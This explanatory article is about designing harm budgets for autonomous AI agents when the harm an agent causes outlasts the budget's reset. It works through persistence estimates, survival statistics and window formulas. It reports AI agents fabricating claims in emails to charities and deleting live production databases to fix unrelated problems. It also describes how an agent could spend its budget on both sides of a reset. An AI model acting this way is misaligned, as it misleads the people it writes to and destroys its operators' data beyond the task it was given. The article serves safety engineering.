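# How long the budget window of an autonomous AI agent should be when the harm it does outlasts the reset

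## What a harm budget is, and how it can refill while the harm continues

A harm budget is a cap on the total harm that an AI agent may risk before software stops it or makes it ask a person for approval. Each risky action uses up points. When the points run out, the agent has to wait for the budget to refill, which may happen after a day, at the end of a task or gradually. A daily budget refills at midnight whether or not anyone has repaired the harm, unlike a credit card limit, which comes back when the holder pays the debt. If a customer record leaks on Monday, strangers still have it on Tuesday, when the agent starts work with a full budget.

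### What an agent does through its tools

A chatbot answers in text, while an agent also acts. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person's input. In the guide's example, an agent processes photos of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each one, picks out the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy. The agent does this work through *tools*, the services and applications the model can operate, such as email, a calendar or expense software. Without tools, the model could read a receipt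 but not file it. The model also works under a *harness*, a set of instructions and guardrails, and a harm budget is one possible guardrail.

Most of the tools AI agents now use can change things outside the model. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that directly modify something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Modifying tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often agents called a tool, but this limitation probably does not explain such a large increase.

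Most single actions do little or no damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers and found that only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude rated each call in isolation, so the figure doesn't measure the cumulative harm of a long run of calls, which is what matters for a harm budget.

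Small actions can add up through repetition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before a person notices. Actions that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent might widen access to a shared folder in the morning and save a customer list there in the afternoon. Neither step is alarming by itself, but together they expose the list to more people.

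A small real case comes from the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, and most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. One charity had politely declined to use a tool that the agents had built. Over tens of emails, the agents turned this refusal into a claim that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. By luck, the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

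### How a budget caps the sum

Checking each action separately can miss all this, since every email in a bad batch may look acceptable by itself. A cap on the total can catch it. Operators already cap total spending. AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with software checking them before each call rather than raising an alert afterwards. It also recommends placing the controls outside the agent's own loop, so that a manipulated prompt cannot make the agent bypass them. A harm budget can use the same kind of controls, but it has to count something other than spending, because sending a customer's file to the wrong address costs almost nothing in computing.

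A harm budget counts the *charge* for each action, which is the number of points the action uses. The charge represents the harm that the operator expects to remain after any available repair, a convention that follows *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026). If a wrong email uses 1 point, five wrong emails use 5. An operator who has to set the charge before knowing how an action will turn out can use the average. If one email in fifty is wrong, the charge for each email is 0.02 points.

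The *ledger* is the record of the charges that currently count against the budget. With a budget of 10 points and charges of 1, 3 and 5 in the ledger, the agent has 1 point left. A *reset* clears the ledger, on a schedule or at the end of a task, so the agent has all 10 points available again.

Budgets that reset by the clock usually use a *fixed window*, such as a calendar day, and all charges disappear when it ends. If the day ends at midnight, a charge made at 11 p.m. counts for one hour, while one made at 1 a.m. counts for 23 hours. Google's daily request quotas for its Gemini models work this way and reset at midnight Pacific time. A *rolling window* always ends at the present moment, so each charge expires when it reaches a set age. In a 24-hour rolling window, a charge made at 3 p.m. on Monday expires at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Google applies its daily limit of 2,000 messages for Workspace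 Gmail accounts over a rolling 24 hours.

Charges can also fade instead of vanishing. The *half-life* of a fading quantity is the time it takes to fall by half. With a half-life of 7 days, a charge of 4 points counts as 2 points after one week and as 1 point after two. Harms can fade too. If a misleading notice confuses 100 customers today and 50 of them are still confused in three days, the half-life of the confusion is three days so far.

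### The life of a charge and the life of a harm

Designers choose how long a charge stays in the ledger by entering a value such as "midnight", "24 hours" or "7 days" in a configuration file. Changing that value doesn't affect how long the harm lasts.

*Persistence* is the time from the harmful action until its consequences have ended. It usually includes *detection delay*, the time until someone responsible learns of the action, and *repair time*, the time from detection until people have restored everything they can. Suppose an agent opens a server to the public at 9 a.m. on Monday, an engineer notices at 3 p.m., and the team has closed it and checked everything by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The detection delay is 6 hours and the repair time is 18 hours. Persistence is 24 hours if nobody got in, but longer if someone copied a file in the meantime, because that harm continues after the repair is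 complete.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, explain why repair often doesn't fully undo a change. They set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Deleting a public message fails the third condition because its readers still know what it said. Restoring can also cause new damage. In their experiments, putting back the saved copy of a file erased what someone else had since written in it. Removing a table that an agent had added to a database could also erase a new row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A log could therefore record the database as "restored" without showing that the row was lost.

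Large online services face a milder form of this mismatch. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter on reliability targets, describes an *error budget*, which is the number of failures a service is allowed in a given period. A service that aims for 99.9% success and receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, so an outage with 1,500 failures uses half the budget. Google considers rolling windows closer to users' experience than calendar months, because a user who suffers a large outage on the last day of a month "doesn't suddenly forget about it" on the first day of the next. The same reasoning counts against resetting an agent's harm budget at midnight, since its mistakes can still matter the next day.

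An operator still has to choose the length of a rolling window. Google recommends four weeks as a good general-purpose length, and it counts in whole weeks so that every window contains the same number of weekends. That is sensible, but it accounts for traffic patterns rather than how long people remember an outage. Similarly, moving a harm budget from a calendar day to a rolling 24 hours removes only the jump at midnight. In either case, a harm that lasts two weeks stops counting against the budget long before it ends.

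A charge can stay on the ledger after the harm has ended, or expire while the harm continues. In the first case, the agent sits idle or keeps asking for approval over a problem that ended long ago. This wastes work, and the people waiting for the agent will complain. In the second case, the ledger doesn't show the continuing harm. The amount to watch is therefore the *outstanding harm*, the sum of all harm done and not yet ended at a given moment, whether or not the ledger still shows it. If the ledger stands at 0 and last week's mistakes still amount to 20 points, outstanding harm is 20, even though the budget is full and the agent may act again.

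### An example with round figures

Suppose a company's agent answers customer email, edits a customer database and changes cloud settings, which control, among other things, who can reach the company's servers. It can make three kinds of mistake. The figures are made up for illustration, and a real operator would have to replace every one.

| Mistake | Charge | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|
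| Wrong email to a customer | 1 point | 14 days |
| Bad cloud setting | 3 points | 1 day |
| Exposed customer record | 5 points | It never stops mattering |

The agent has a budget of 10 points of new harm a day, and the company will tolerate up to 60 points of outstanding harm at once. The budget resets at midnight, regardless of how much harm is still outstanding.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each harm stays at its full size until it ends, though real harms often fade. We also assume that the company learns of each mistake immediately and enters the charge in the ledger that day, though in practice companies often find out late.

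Suppose that on Monday the agent exposes one record, sends two wrong emails and makes one bad cloud setting. The charges are 5, 2 and 3 points, which use up the budget exactly, so the agent stops. At midnight the ledger resets to 0, but the outstanding harm is still 10. By the end of Tuesday the cloud setting no longer matters, and 7 points remain. Two weeks after the mistakes, the emails no longer matter either, and the last 5 points remain permanently.

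One such Monday is well within what the company will tolerate, but the budget permits the same harm on Tuesday and every day after. Each repetition adds 7 points that outlast the following day, and the current day's cloud setting adds 3, so outstanding harm at the end of day *n* is 7*n* + 3 for the first two weeks. It reaches 59 points on the eighth day and passes the company's limit on the ninth, at 66. The agent has stayed within its budget on all nine days, and the ledger has never shown more than 10.

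A careful company would hopefully notice before the ninth day and fix whatever keeps exposing records. But the budget would not alert it to the problem, because an agent that uses its full allowance every day has the same ledger entry on day nine as on day one.

### What the designer has to decide

Choosing a window that respects the limit of 60 takes more than picking a larger number of days. The designer has to answer several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

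1. How long do the harms that this agent can cause actually last, and how can anyone measure that while some of them are still going on?
2. Given those durations and a limit on outstanding harm, how long must a charge stay in the ledger?
3. If charges fade gradually instead of expiring, what half-life should they have?
4. What should happen to the charge for a harm that never ends, such as the exposed record?
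5. What is a daily or per-task reset still good for, and which longer limits does it need beside it?
6. How should the ledger treat a mistake that comes to light weeks later, and when does a repair earn budget back?
7. How can the operator test the chosen window on past records, and what should lead to a revision?

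## Measuring how long agent-caused harms last

An operator can look up in a configuration file how long a charge counts against an agent's budget, but has to estimate how long a harm lasts from records of past mistakes. Most operators don't have many of those records yet. Good published figures exist for leaked credentials and for how long intruders go unnoticed, but for agents' own mistakes there is little beyond a handful of incidents.

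### Three parts with different causes

Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong renewal date. The customer complains two days later, and support sends a correction within an hour. By then the customer has cancelled a contract, and reinstating it takes three weeks. The harm persists for 23 days and one hour. An operator who recorded only that total might hire more support staff, which could save at most an hour.

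Detection delay depends on who looks at the agent's work and how often. Repair time depends on backups, permissions and how fast a supplier answers. The harm that remains after repair depends mostly on people outside the company, such as whoever read the message or copied the file. The practical reason for estimating each part separately is that one can change while the others stay the same. For example, if the company starts reviewing the agent's work every evening, its old detection figures go out of date, but its repair figures are still good.

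For every incident, the operator should record four times: when the agent acted, when someone responsible learned of it, when people had restored everything they could, and when the last consequences ended. The fourth will often be unknown. The operator should then record the date of the last check instead, which is nearly as useful.

### How long mistakes go unnoticed

The best figures on detection come from computer security. They describe intrusions and data breaches rather than agent errors, so a budget should not use them unadjusted.

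Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures *dwell time*, the period an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working in companies' IT jobs. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for almost 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found the backdoor, they could no longer see how it had got there.

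IBM's yearly survey of breached organisations gives much longer times. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the 602 organisations in the 2026 edition took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 in all. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that this was the first increase after five years of improvement, and that breaches of data stored in several places took 256 days.

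Mandiant's figure is 14 days and IBM's is 183 partly because Mandiant reports a median and IBM a mean. Half of Mandiant's cases were discovered within two weeks, but a few cases that last a year or more can pull a mean far above the median. The two also studied different organisations in different ways, so the gap doesn't reflect only the effect of the long cases.

An agent's mistakes should usually be easier to find than an intruder's, because the agent isn't normally trying to hide and its actions are logged under its own name. When an agent deletes a live database, the website stops working and people notice within minutes. But a wrong delivery address in a customer record triggers no alert and can go unnoticed until someone posts a parcel. I therefore expect detection delays for agents to fall into two groups, with obvious failures found in minutes and subtle ones in weeks.

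Two lessons do carry over. Operators should keep an agent's logs for longer than the longest detection delay they want to measure, and they should count outsiders' complaints as a means of detection. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time.

### Messages and payments

Gmail's undo button works for at most 30 seconds after sending. After that, deleting the email removes only the sender's copy. Some chat services let senders delete a message for everyone over a longer period, but this doesn't help if someone has already read it and acted on it.

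Researchers disagree about how serious a sent email is. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes it as *compensable*, meaning that it can't be undone exactly but a further action, here a correction, can lead to an acceptable result. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, irreversible. Each classification is reasonable for some emails. A correction deals quite well with a wrong meeting time, but does nothing for an email that contains another customer's bank details. An operator should record the two kinds separately and count the second as leaked data.

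The harm from a correctable email ends when the reader has the right information and has reversed anything they did because of the wrong information. A company can't observe that directly, but it can use the date of the last complaint or support ticket about the email as a substitute. This leaves out customers who were misled and never wrote in.

Payments have the same structure with longer periods. In the United States, a credit card holder has 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error in writing. A company that pays a supplier by bank transfer often has less protection and may depend on the supplier's willingness to return the money. Zhai and colleagues class a settled transaction as irreversible and a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee as compensable. The fee is the harm that remains after repair. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund command doesn't show that a refund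 settles everything. Their reviewer left two tools from the payment company Stripe unrated, one for setting up recipients and one for converting currency, because there was too little evidence of what they do.

When there is an undo period, how long a harm lasts depends heavily on when the mistake is found. If the company finds a wrong payment on day 50, a refund may end the harm some weeks later, but if it finds the payment on day 70, the harm may be permanent. The useful figure for the operator is therefore the share of such mistakes that its staff find before the deadline, because an average of the two outcomes would describe neither.

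### Leaked credentials and personal data

When an agent saves a credential, such as a password, access key or token, in a public code repository, removing it from the latest version doesn't help much. According to GitHub's documentation, the credential stays accessible in the repository's history, so its owner has to revoke and replace it.

Owners often don't revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for them, retests old finds to see whether they still work. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the credentials that had been valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later. For later leaks, the report puts the share still working at 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

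Suppose GitGuardian tested all four groups in January 2026. The leaks from 2025 were then about half a year old on average, and owners had already revoked 23% of them. At that pace, half would be revoked after about 16 months. But the leaks from 2022 were about three and a half years old, and owners had revoked only 36%. During 2025, owners revoked roughly one in twelve of the 2022 credentials that still worked, which corresponds to a half-life of almost eight years. Owners evidently revoke a credential soon or hardly at all, so an operator who projected the revocation rate from the first six months would greatly underestimate how long the remaining credentials keep working.

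The comparison is imperfect because habits may have changed between 2022 and 2025, and GitGuardian has no automatic check for 46% of critical credentials. The figures also cover public code on GitHub, much of which people wrote without an agent, although code changes co-written with Claude Code leaked credentials at about twice the usual rate. Finally, the figures describe leaks that nobody knows about or acts on, whereas a company that knows its agent has leaked a key can revoke it within minutes.

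Revoking a key ends the exposure, but it doesn't undo what a thief has already done with the key. When an attacker broke into Railway, a cloud hosting company, the first exploit occurred at 07:28 UTC on 20 October and was discovered at 13:58, six and a half hours later (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). The attacker obtained and decrypted stored settings from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, including keys to paid AI services. Thieves used stolen keys for roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. An agent that posted the same keys on a public page would have exposed customers to the same misuse, though no agent error caused this intrusion.

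Nobody can revoke a date of birth or a diagnosis. The operator can close the leak and ask search engines to remove copies, which is roughly what IBM's 64 days of "containing" a breach cover, but the harm to the people concerned continues afterwards. Some personal data do lose value with time, such as an old address after someone moves house, but an operator cannot observe this for thousands of strangers. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let operators lower the class of an action when they have a good backup, except when the action discloses information.

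### Deleted and corrupted data

The backup schedule sets the deadline for recovering corrupted data. Railway's *Backups* lists three schedules, which keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. Suppose a customer has switched on all three and an agent corrupts some records. The table shows which clean copy is certain to exist, depending on how long the corruption goes unnoticed.

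| Discovery after the error | Clean copy that certainly exists | Work from before the error that it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 days | Daily | Up to 1 day |
| 5 to 20 days | Weekly | Up to 7 days |
| 20 to 59 days | Monthly | Up to 30 days |
| 59 to 89 days | None, though a monthly copy may survive | Up to 30 days |
| After 89 days | None | Everything the agent corrupted |

The first limit is 5 days rather than 6 because the last clean copy may already be a day old when the error happens. If agent errors stayed hidden as long as the intruders in Mandiant's data, the daily copies would be useless in more than half of cases.

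Restoring an old copy can also erase work that people have entered since the error. Waghmare and Sufi tried two more careful methods on files that someone else had edited after the agent. The first restored the saved copy only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did, so it kept the later work but left the agent's error in place. The second compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's change. It succeeded when the other person had edited a different paragraph. When both had edited the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person.

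In Git, which records versions of code, the standard undo command reversed an agent's ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). If a colleague had made another commit since, the command removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's. If the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way. In SQLite, a small database, a saved old value could reverse an agent's update even after someone had edited another row. If someone had since changed the same row, the reversal matched nothing and left the newer value in place.

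The longer damaged data goes unnoticed, the more people will have built on it, and someone has to sort their work from the agent's by hand. Late discovery therefore tends to lengthen repair as well. Restoring to a separate database helps with the sorting. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a restore that creates a new database and leaves the existing one unchanged, so that staff can compare the two and copy across only what is missing.

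### Three deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. He alerted the database's host, Railway, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime he restored a three-month-old backup. He spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect cars.

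6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the data's recovery on Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message about the recovery dated Monday 27 April. Repair therefore took two to three days, most of it spent reaching someone who could do the work.

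Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume through the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. But Railway turned out to have backups it could use for PocketOS. An operator would have recorded such a loss as permanent based on the forum answer, but as lasting two or three days based on the PocketOS case.

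Neither figure is a good guide to the next deletion, because Railway changed its system the same week. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers now have 48 hours to reverse deletions made through this route, as they already did for deletions made on the company's website. A deletion that someone notices the same day should now take minutes to undo, but one that nobody notices until the third day may be much worse.

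Public records can also stay wrong after the parties have issued corrections. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international AI incident monitor, lists significant data loss among the consequences. Anyone using such a database to estimate how long harms last should check how each case ended.

The second case concerns DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to update a website. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which parts were real, and the agent deleted the live network, services and database. Grigorev noticed while the deletion was still running. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* he recalls that Amazon's support replied in 40 minutes and still had a copy of the deleted backup, but needed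 24 hours to give him access to it. He then rebuilt the database from that copy. He now pays 10% more for Amazon's services, according to the full title of his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Infrastructure failures like this one are comparatively easy to time because the outage has a clear start and end. The harm is much harder to date when an agent only slows a service down or switches off its backups. The operator then has to take the start from the log of configuration changes.

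The third case is a warning about attribution. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere. The newspaper's sources spoke of many hundred days of work. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) quotes TV4's programme director as confirming that the raw footage survived. The series needs a new edit and will start in 2027. On TV4's account this shouldn't count as an agent incident, but it still gives a fair idea of how long such a loss would last if an agent caused it, because re-editing a season takes the same time however the first version was lost.

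| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI agent | AI agent, after a setup mistake | Human error, according to TV4 |
| Act | 24 April | Early 2026 | Before 14 October |
| Discovery | Within 10 minutes | During the deletion | Before 14 October |
| Restoration | 26 or 27 April | A little over a day later | New edit, with the premiere in 2027 |
| Permanent loss | No data, but a weekend of disrupted rentals | No data, but a higher bill | The original edit |

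All three cases made the news because somebody lost a lot at once. Such losses are easy to notice, so the cases can't show how long a typical agent error stays hidden. They are more informative about repair. In both agent cases, the supplier held a copy that the customer couldn't see, and most of the repair time went to waiting for the supplier.

### Classes as a substitute for records

An operator with a new agent has no incidents to time, but can at least ask what kind of recovery is possible for each tool. In a November 2026 study, Waghmare and Sufi proposed five classes for this purpose and applied them to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

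| Class | What recovery involves | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | 333 (62.1%) | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | 31 (5.8%) | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 (3.4%) | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
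| R3, hard to recover | A person or outside process must help, or the effort has no clear limit | 39 (7.3%) | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | 115 (21.5%) | Never act without authorisation |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115, or 57%, are in the irreversible class. This percentage isn't comparable to Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because Waghmare and Sufi count each tool once, however rarely agents use it, and start from the broadest effect it can have. A database tool that can delete everything goes in a high class even if agents mostly use it to look up addresses.

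The operator can use the classes to decide which part of persistence to measure first, although they don't specify durations. For an R1 action, that will mostly be detection delay, since restoring a saved state is quick. For R3, it will be the response time of the person or supplier whose help the operator needs. For R4, the operator should assume that the harm is permanent until it has evidence otherwise.

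The labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. One of the researchers, Sufi, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, but for 139 of these he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Even so, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels. Sixty-seven were higher and six were lower, so an operator who adopts the published labels may treat some tools as easier to recover from than they are. The recovery experiments used small artificial files and databases on a local machine, and no two people wrote at the same time. The experiments show that particular undo methods can fail, but not how often they fail in a working company.

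### From a list of incidents to a distribution

Suppose the company has recorded ten wrong emails. The harm from seven of them has ended, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 14 days. The harm from the other three is still going on, and has so far lasted 4, 10 and 20 days.

The three unfinished cases, which have lasted 4, 10 and 20 days so far, should each be counted as lasting at least that long. Leaving them out gives a median of 3 days and a maximum of 14, but long harms are more likely to be unfinished, so this discards the cases that matter most. Entering them as exactly 4, 10 and 20 days is also wrong, because it treats today as the end of each harm.

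Statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share of harms that last beyond a given day. For each day on which a harm ends, the company calculates what fraction of the harms known to have lasted until then continued past that day. It then multiplies the fractions up to the given day. On day 1, one of ten harms ends, so 9/10 continue. On day 2, two of the remaining nine end, so the share becomes 9/10 × 7/9, or 70%. The harm that is 4 days old and still continuing is included up to day 4, then leaves the calculation without counting as an ending.

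| Day | Harms under observation | Ending that day | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 36% |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 18% |

The median is now 5 days instead of 3, and an estimated 18% of wrong emails still matter after two weeks. It takes more than 20 days for 90% of the harms to end. The company can't yet get an exact figure from the records, so it should write "more than 20 days" rather than invent a number.

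The time within which a given share of harms end is a *quantile*. A high quantile, such as 95%, is more useful than the mean for choosing a window. The mean doesn't measure how long the operator must wait until most harms are over, and nobody can calculate it reliably while long cases remain open. If one harm is permanent, the mean is infinite, but the 95% quantile is still finite as long as fewer than 5% of harms are permanent.

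A high quantile can also miss rare harms that last a long time. Suppose that 99 of 100 bad settings cause harm for one day each and the other causes harm for 1,000 days. The 95% quantile is one day, and the mean is about 11 days, which matches none of them. The single long case accounts for 91% of all the days of harm. The operator should therefore list the longest cases beside the quantile and find out what they have in common. Often they will be a different kind of harm, as when a bad setting let someone copy a file, and then they belong in a separate category.

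Estimating a high quantile takes more records than most operators will have. With ten finished cases, the longest harm has only a 40% chance of exceeding the true 95% quantile. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 cases, assuming the cases are independent and of the same kind. With 13 cases or fewer, the longest harm is more likely than not to fall short of the true quantile. With 30 cases it still falls short about one time in five, so a careful operator will add a margin.

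Three further points affect the calculation:

- Harms should count by their points, so that a harm of 5 points has five times the weight of a harm of 1 point. Otherwise many small, short harms will hide a few large, long ones.
- The quantiles of the parts don't add up. If people find 95% of mistakes within 10 days and repair 95% within 5 days of finding them, it follows only that they have repaired at least 90% within 15 days. The company should calculate the total for each incident first and take the quantile afterwards.
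- The records contain only harms that somebody has found. Recent mistakes with a long detection delay are still missing, which makes detection look faster than it is. Checking a random sample of old actions reveals some of them, and the ledger needs a rule for charging them late.

### Durations for the example company

The company with the email, database and cloud agent can now split each duration in its table into parts. The figures are still made up. Each total represents a 95% quantile, and its parts show how one slow case of that length might break down. In the first version of the example, the company learned of every mistake immediately. Now it may not, and the same totals include any delay before it finds out.

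An email that discloses personal data counts as an exposed record, and so does a bad setting if the access log shows that an outsider copied customer data.

| Mistake | Charge | Detection delay | Repair time | After repair | Persistence | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong email | 1 point | 2 days | 1 day | 11 days | 14 days | Sent mail, complaints, last related ticket |
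| Bad cloud setting | 3 points | 6 hours | 18 hours | Nothing, if no outsider got in | 1 day | Configuration log, access log |
| Exposed customer record | 5 points | 10 days | 2 days | No end | Permanent | Access log, date the company closed the leak |

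## Calculating a window from a limit on outstanding harm

The example company will tolerate 60 points of outstanding harm, and a wrong email matters for up to 14 days. To turn these two figures into a budget, the company needs to know how much harm can build up while each window stays within its cap.

The calculation starts with only wrong emails, charged at 1 point each. It assumes that each email matters for exactly 14 days and that its charge enters the ledger when the agent sends the email.

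### The most harm a budget allows

Let *D* be the number of days a harm lasts, *W* the length of the window and *B* the cap on charges within a window. A harm is outstanding if the agent caused it less than *D* days ago, so outstanding harm equals the total charged in the last *D* days.

With a rolling window, no stretch of *W* days can contain more than *B* points. Cut the last *D* days into pieces of *W* days, with a shorter piece at the end if the division leaves a remainder. Each piece contains at most *B* points, and the number of pieces is *D*/*W* rounded up. Therefore:

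**Rolling window: outstanding harm ≤ *B* × (*D*/*W*, rounded up)**

An agent can reach this maximum by using the whole cap at once, waiting *W* days for the charges to expire, and using it again. With a cap of 10 points in a rolling 7 days, it could send ten wrong emails on one Monday and ten on the next. All 20 would matter until the third Monday, when the first ten would stop mattering and the agent could send ten more.

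A fixed window allows more, because the last *D* days don't have to begin at a reset. They can begin shortly before one, and the agent may have saved that window's entire budget for its final minutes. This adds one more budget:

**Fixed window: outstanding harm ≤ *B* × (*D*/*W*, rounded up, plus 1)**

For a daily reset and 14-day harm, the multiplier is 15. Suppose the agent sends ten wrong emails late on the evening of 1 June, ten on each of the next 13 days and ten on the morning of 15 June. The emails from 1 June still matter until the evening of 15 June, so outstanding harm reaches 150 points that morning. This is two and a half times the company's limit of 60, which the agent passed on 7 June. If the agent always sent its emails at the same hour, outstanding harm would level off at 140, because ten old emails would stop mattering as ten new ones went out.

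### Budgets spent on both sides of a reset

The extra budget is a familiar problem in computing. antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide to limiting server requests, warns that a fixed window can let through twice the limit around the boundary between two windows.

Real-time systems, which have to finish tasks by a deadline, are an even closer parallel. A *deferrable server* gives unscheduled jobs a budget of processor time and restores it at the end of each period. *Differentiating Network Flows for Priority-Aware Scheduling of Incoming Packets in Real-Time* (2022) describes jobs that use up one budget just before a period ends and the next one immediately afterwards, so engineers must plan for one extra budget in the worst case. The extra matters less when the period is short, because each budget is then small.

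*Scheduling Sporadic and Aperiodic Events in a Hard Real-Time System* (Sprunt, Sha and Lehoczky, 1989) describes the *sporadic server*, which deals with this problem. The server uses a rolling window: it returns each chunk of the budget one period after a job used it, as *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) explains. The refill code needs careful testing, because engineers found that the version in POSIX, an operating-system standard, let jobs use considerably more processor time than their budget allowed.

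European border law went through the same change. Visitors who needed no visa could once stay in the Schengen area for three months within six months of their first entry. In the European Court of Justice's *Nicolae Bot contre Préfet du Val-de-Marne* (2006), the European Commission pointed out a way around this limit. A visitor could enter and leave on the same day to start the six-month period, return for its last three months, leave for a day and come back for three more. The court agreed that the wording allowed a visitor to combine two stays totalling nearly six months. It rejected a rolling interpretation because the text didn't support one, and it worried that the added complexity would lead to uneven enforcement. It left any change to the legislature.

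The legislature later adopted a limit of 90 days in any 180, which took effect on 18 October 2013. The Swiss Federal Department of Justice and Police explained that someone who had spent 30 days in the area in April could still spend 30 there in October. But someone who had spent 90 days there between February and June could no longer stay from August to the end of October, which the old rule had allowed. The court's worry about complexity had some basis, since travellers now have to look back 180 days from each day of their stay, and the Commission provides an online calculator for this.

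Software can do that counting with little memory. A rolling ledger has to store each charge with its time instead of keeping one running total, but in Mohammadi's test a ledger needed only 240 bytes for each live entry.

An auditor should check the formula in the code, because a limit's name can be misleading. The "fixed-window" rule in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, counts the requests accepted in the last *W* units of time, which makes it a rolling window. US aviation law avoids the ambiguity by limiting airline pilots to 100 flight hours "in any 672 consecutive hours" (eCFR, *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations*).

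### The average from Little's law

The two formulas give the worst case for outstanding harm. The average follows from a result about queues, which applies to harms if we treat each one as arriving when the agent acts and leaving when it ends.

Suppose that five wrong emails go out over ten days and matter for 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6 days, all within the period. Together they matter for 20 days, so on average 2 emails are outstanding at a time. Multiplying the rate of half an email a day by the mean duration of 4 days also gives 2. The results agree because both calculations use the same 20 days. In general:

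**Average outstanding harm = points charged per day × mean persistence**

This is Little's law. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves that it holds exactly for any finite record, even if the agent is busy on some days and idle on others. Harms already open when the record starts count as arrivals, and only days within the record count towards a harm's duration. *Classification of Discrete-Time Queues* (2025) gives a proof for time counted in whole steps, such as days. The company only has to count consistently, so a harm that it records as lasting three days must appear in three daily totals.

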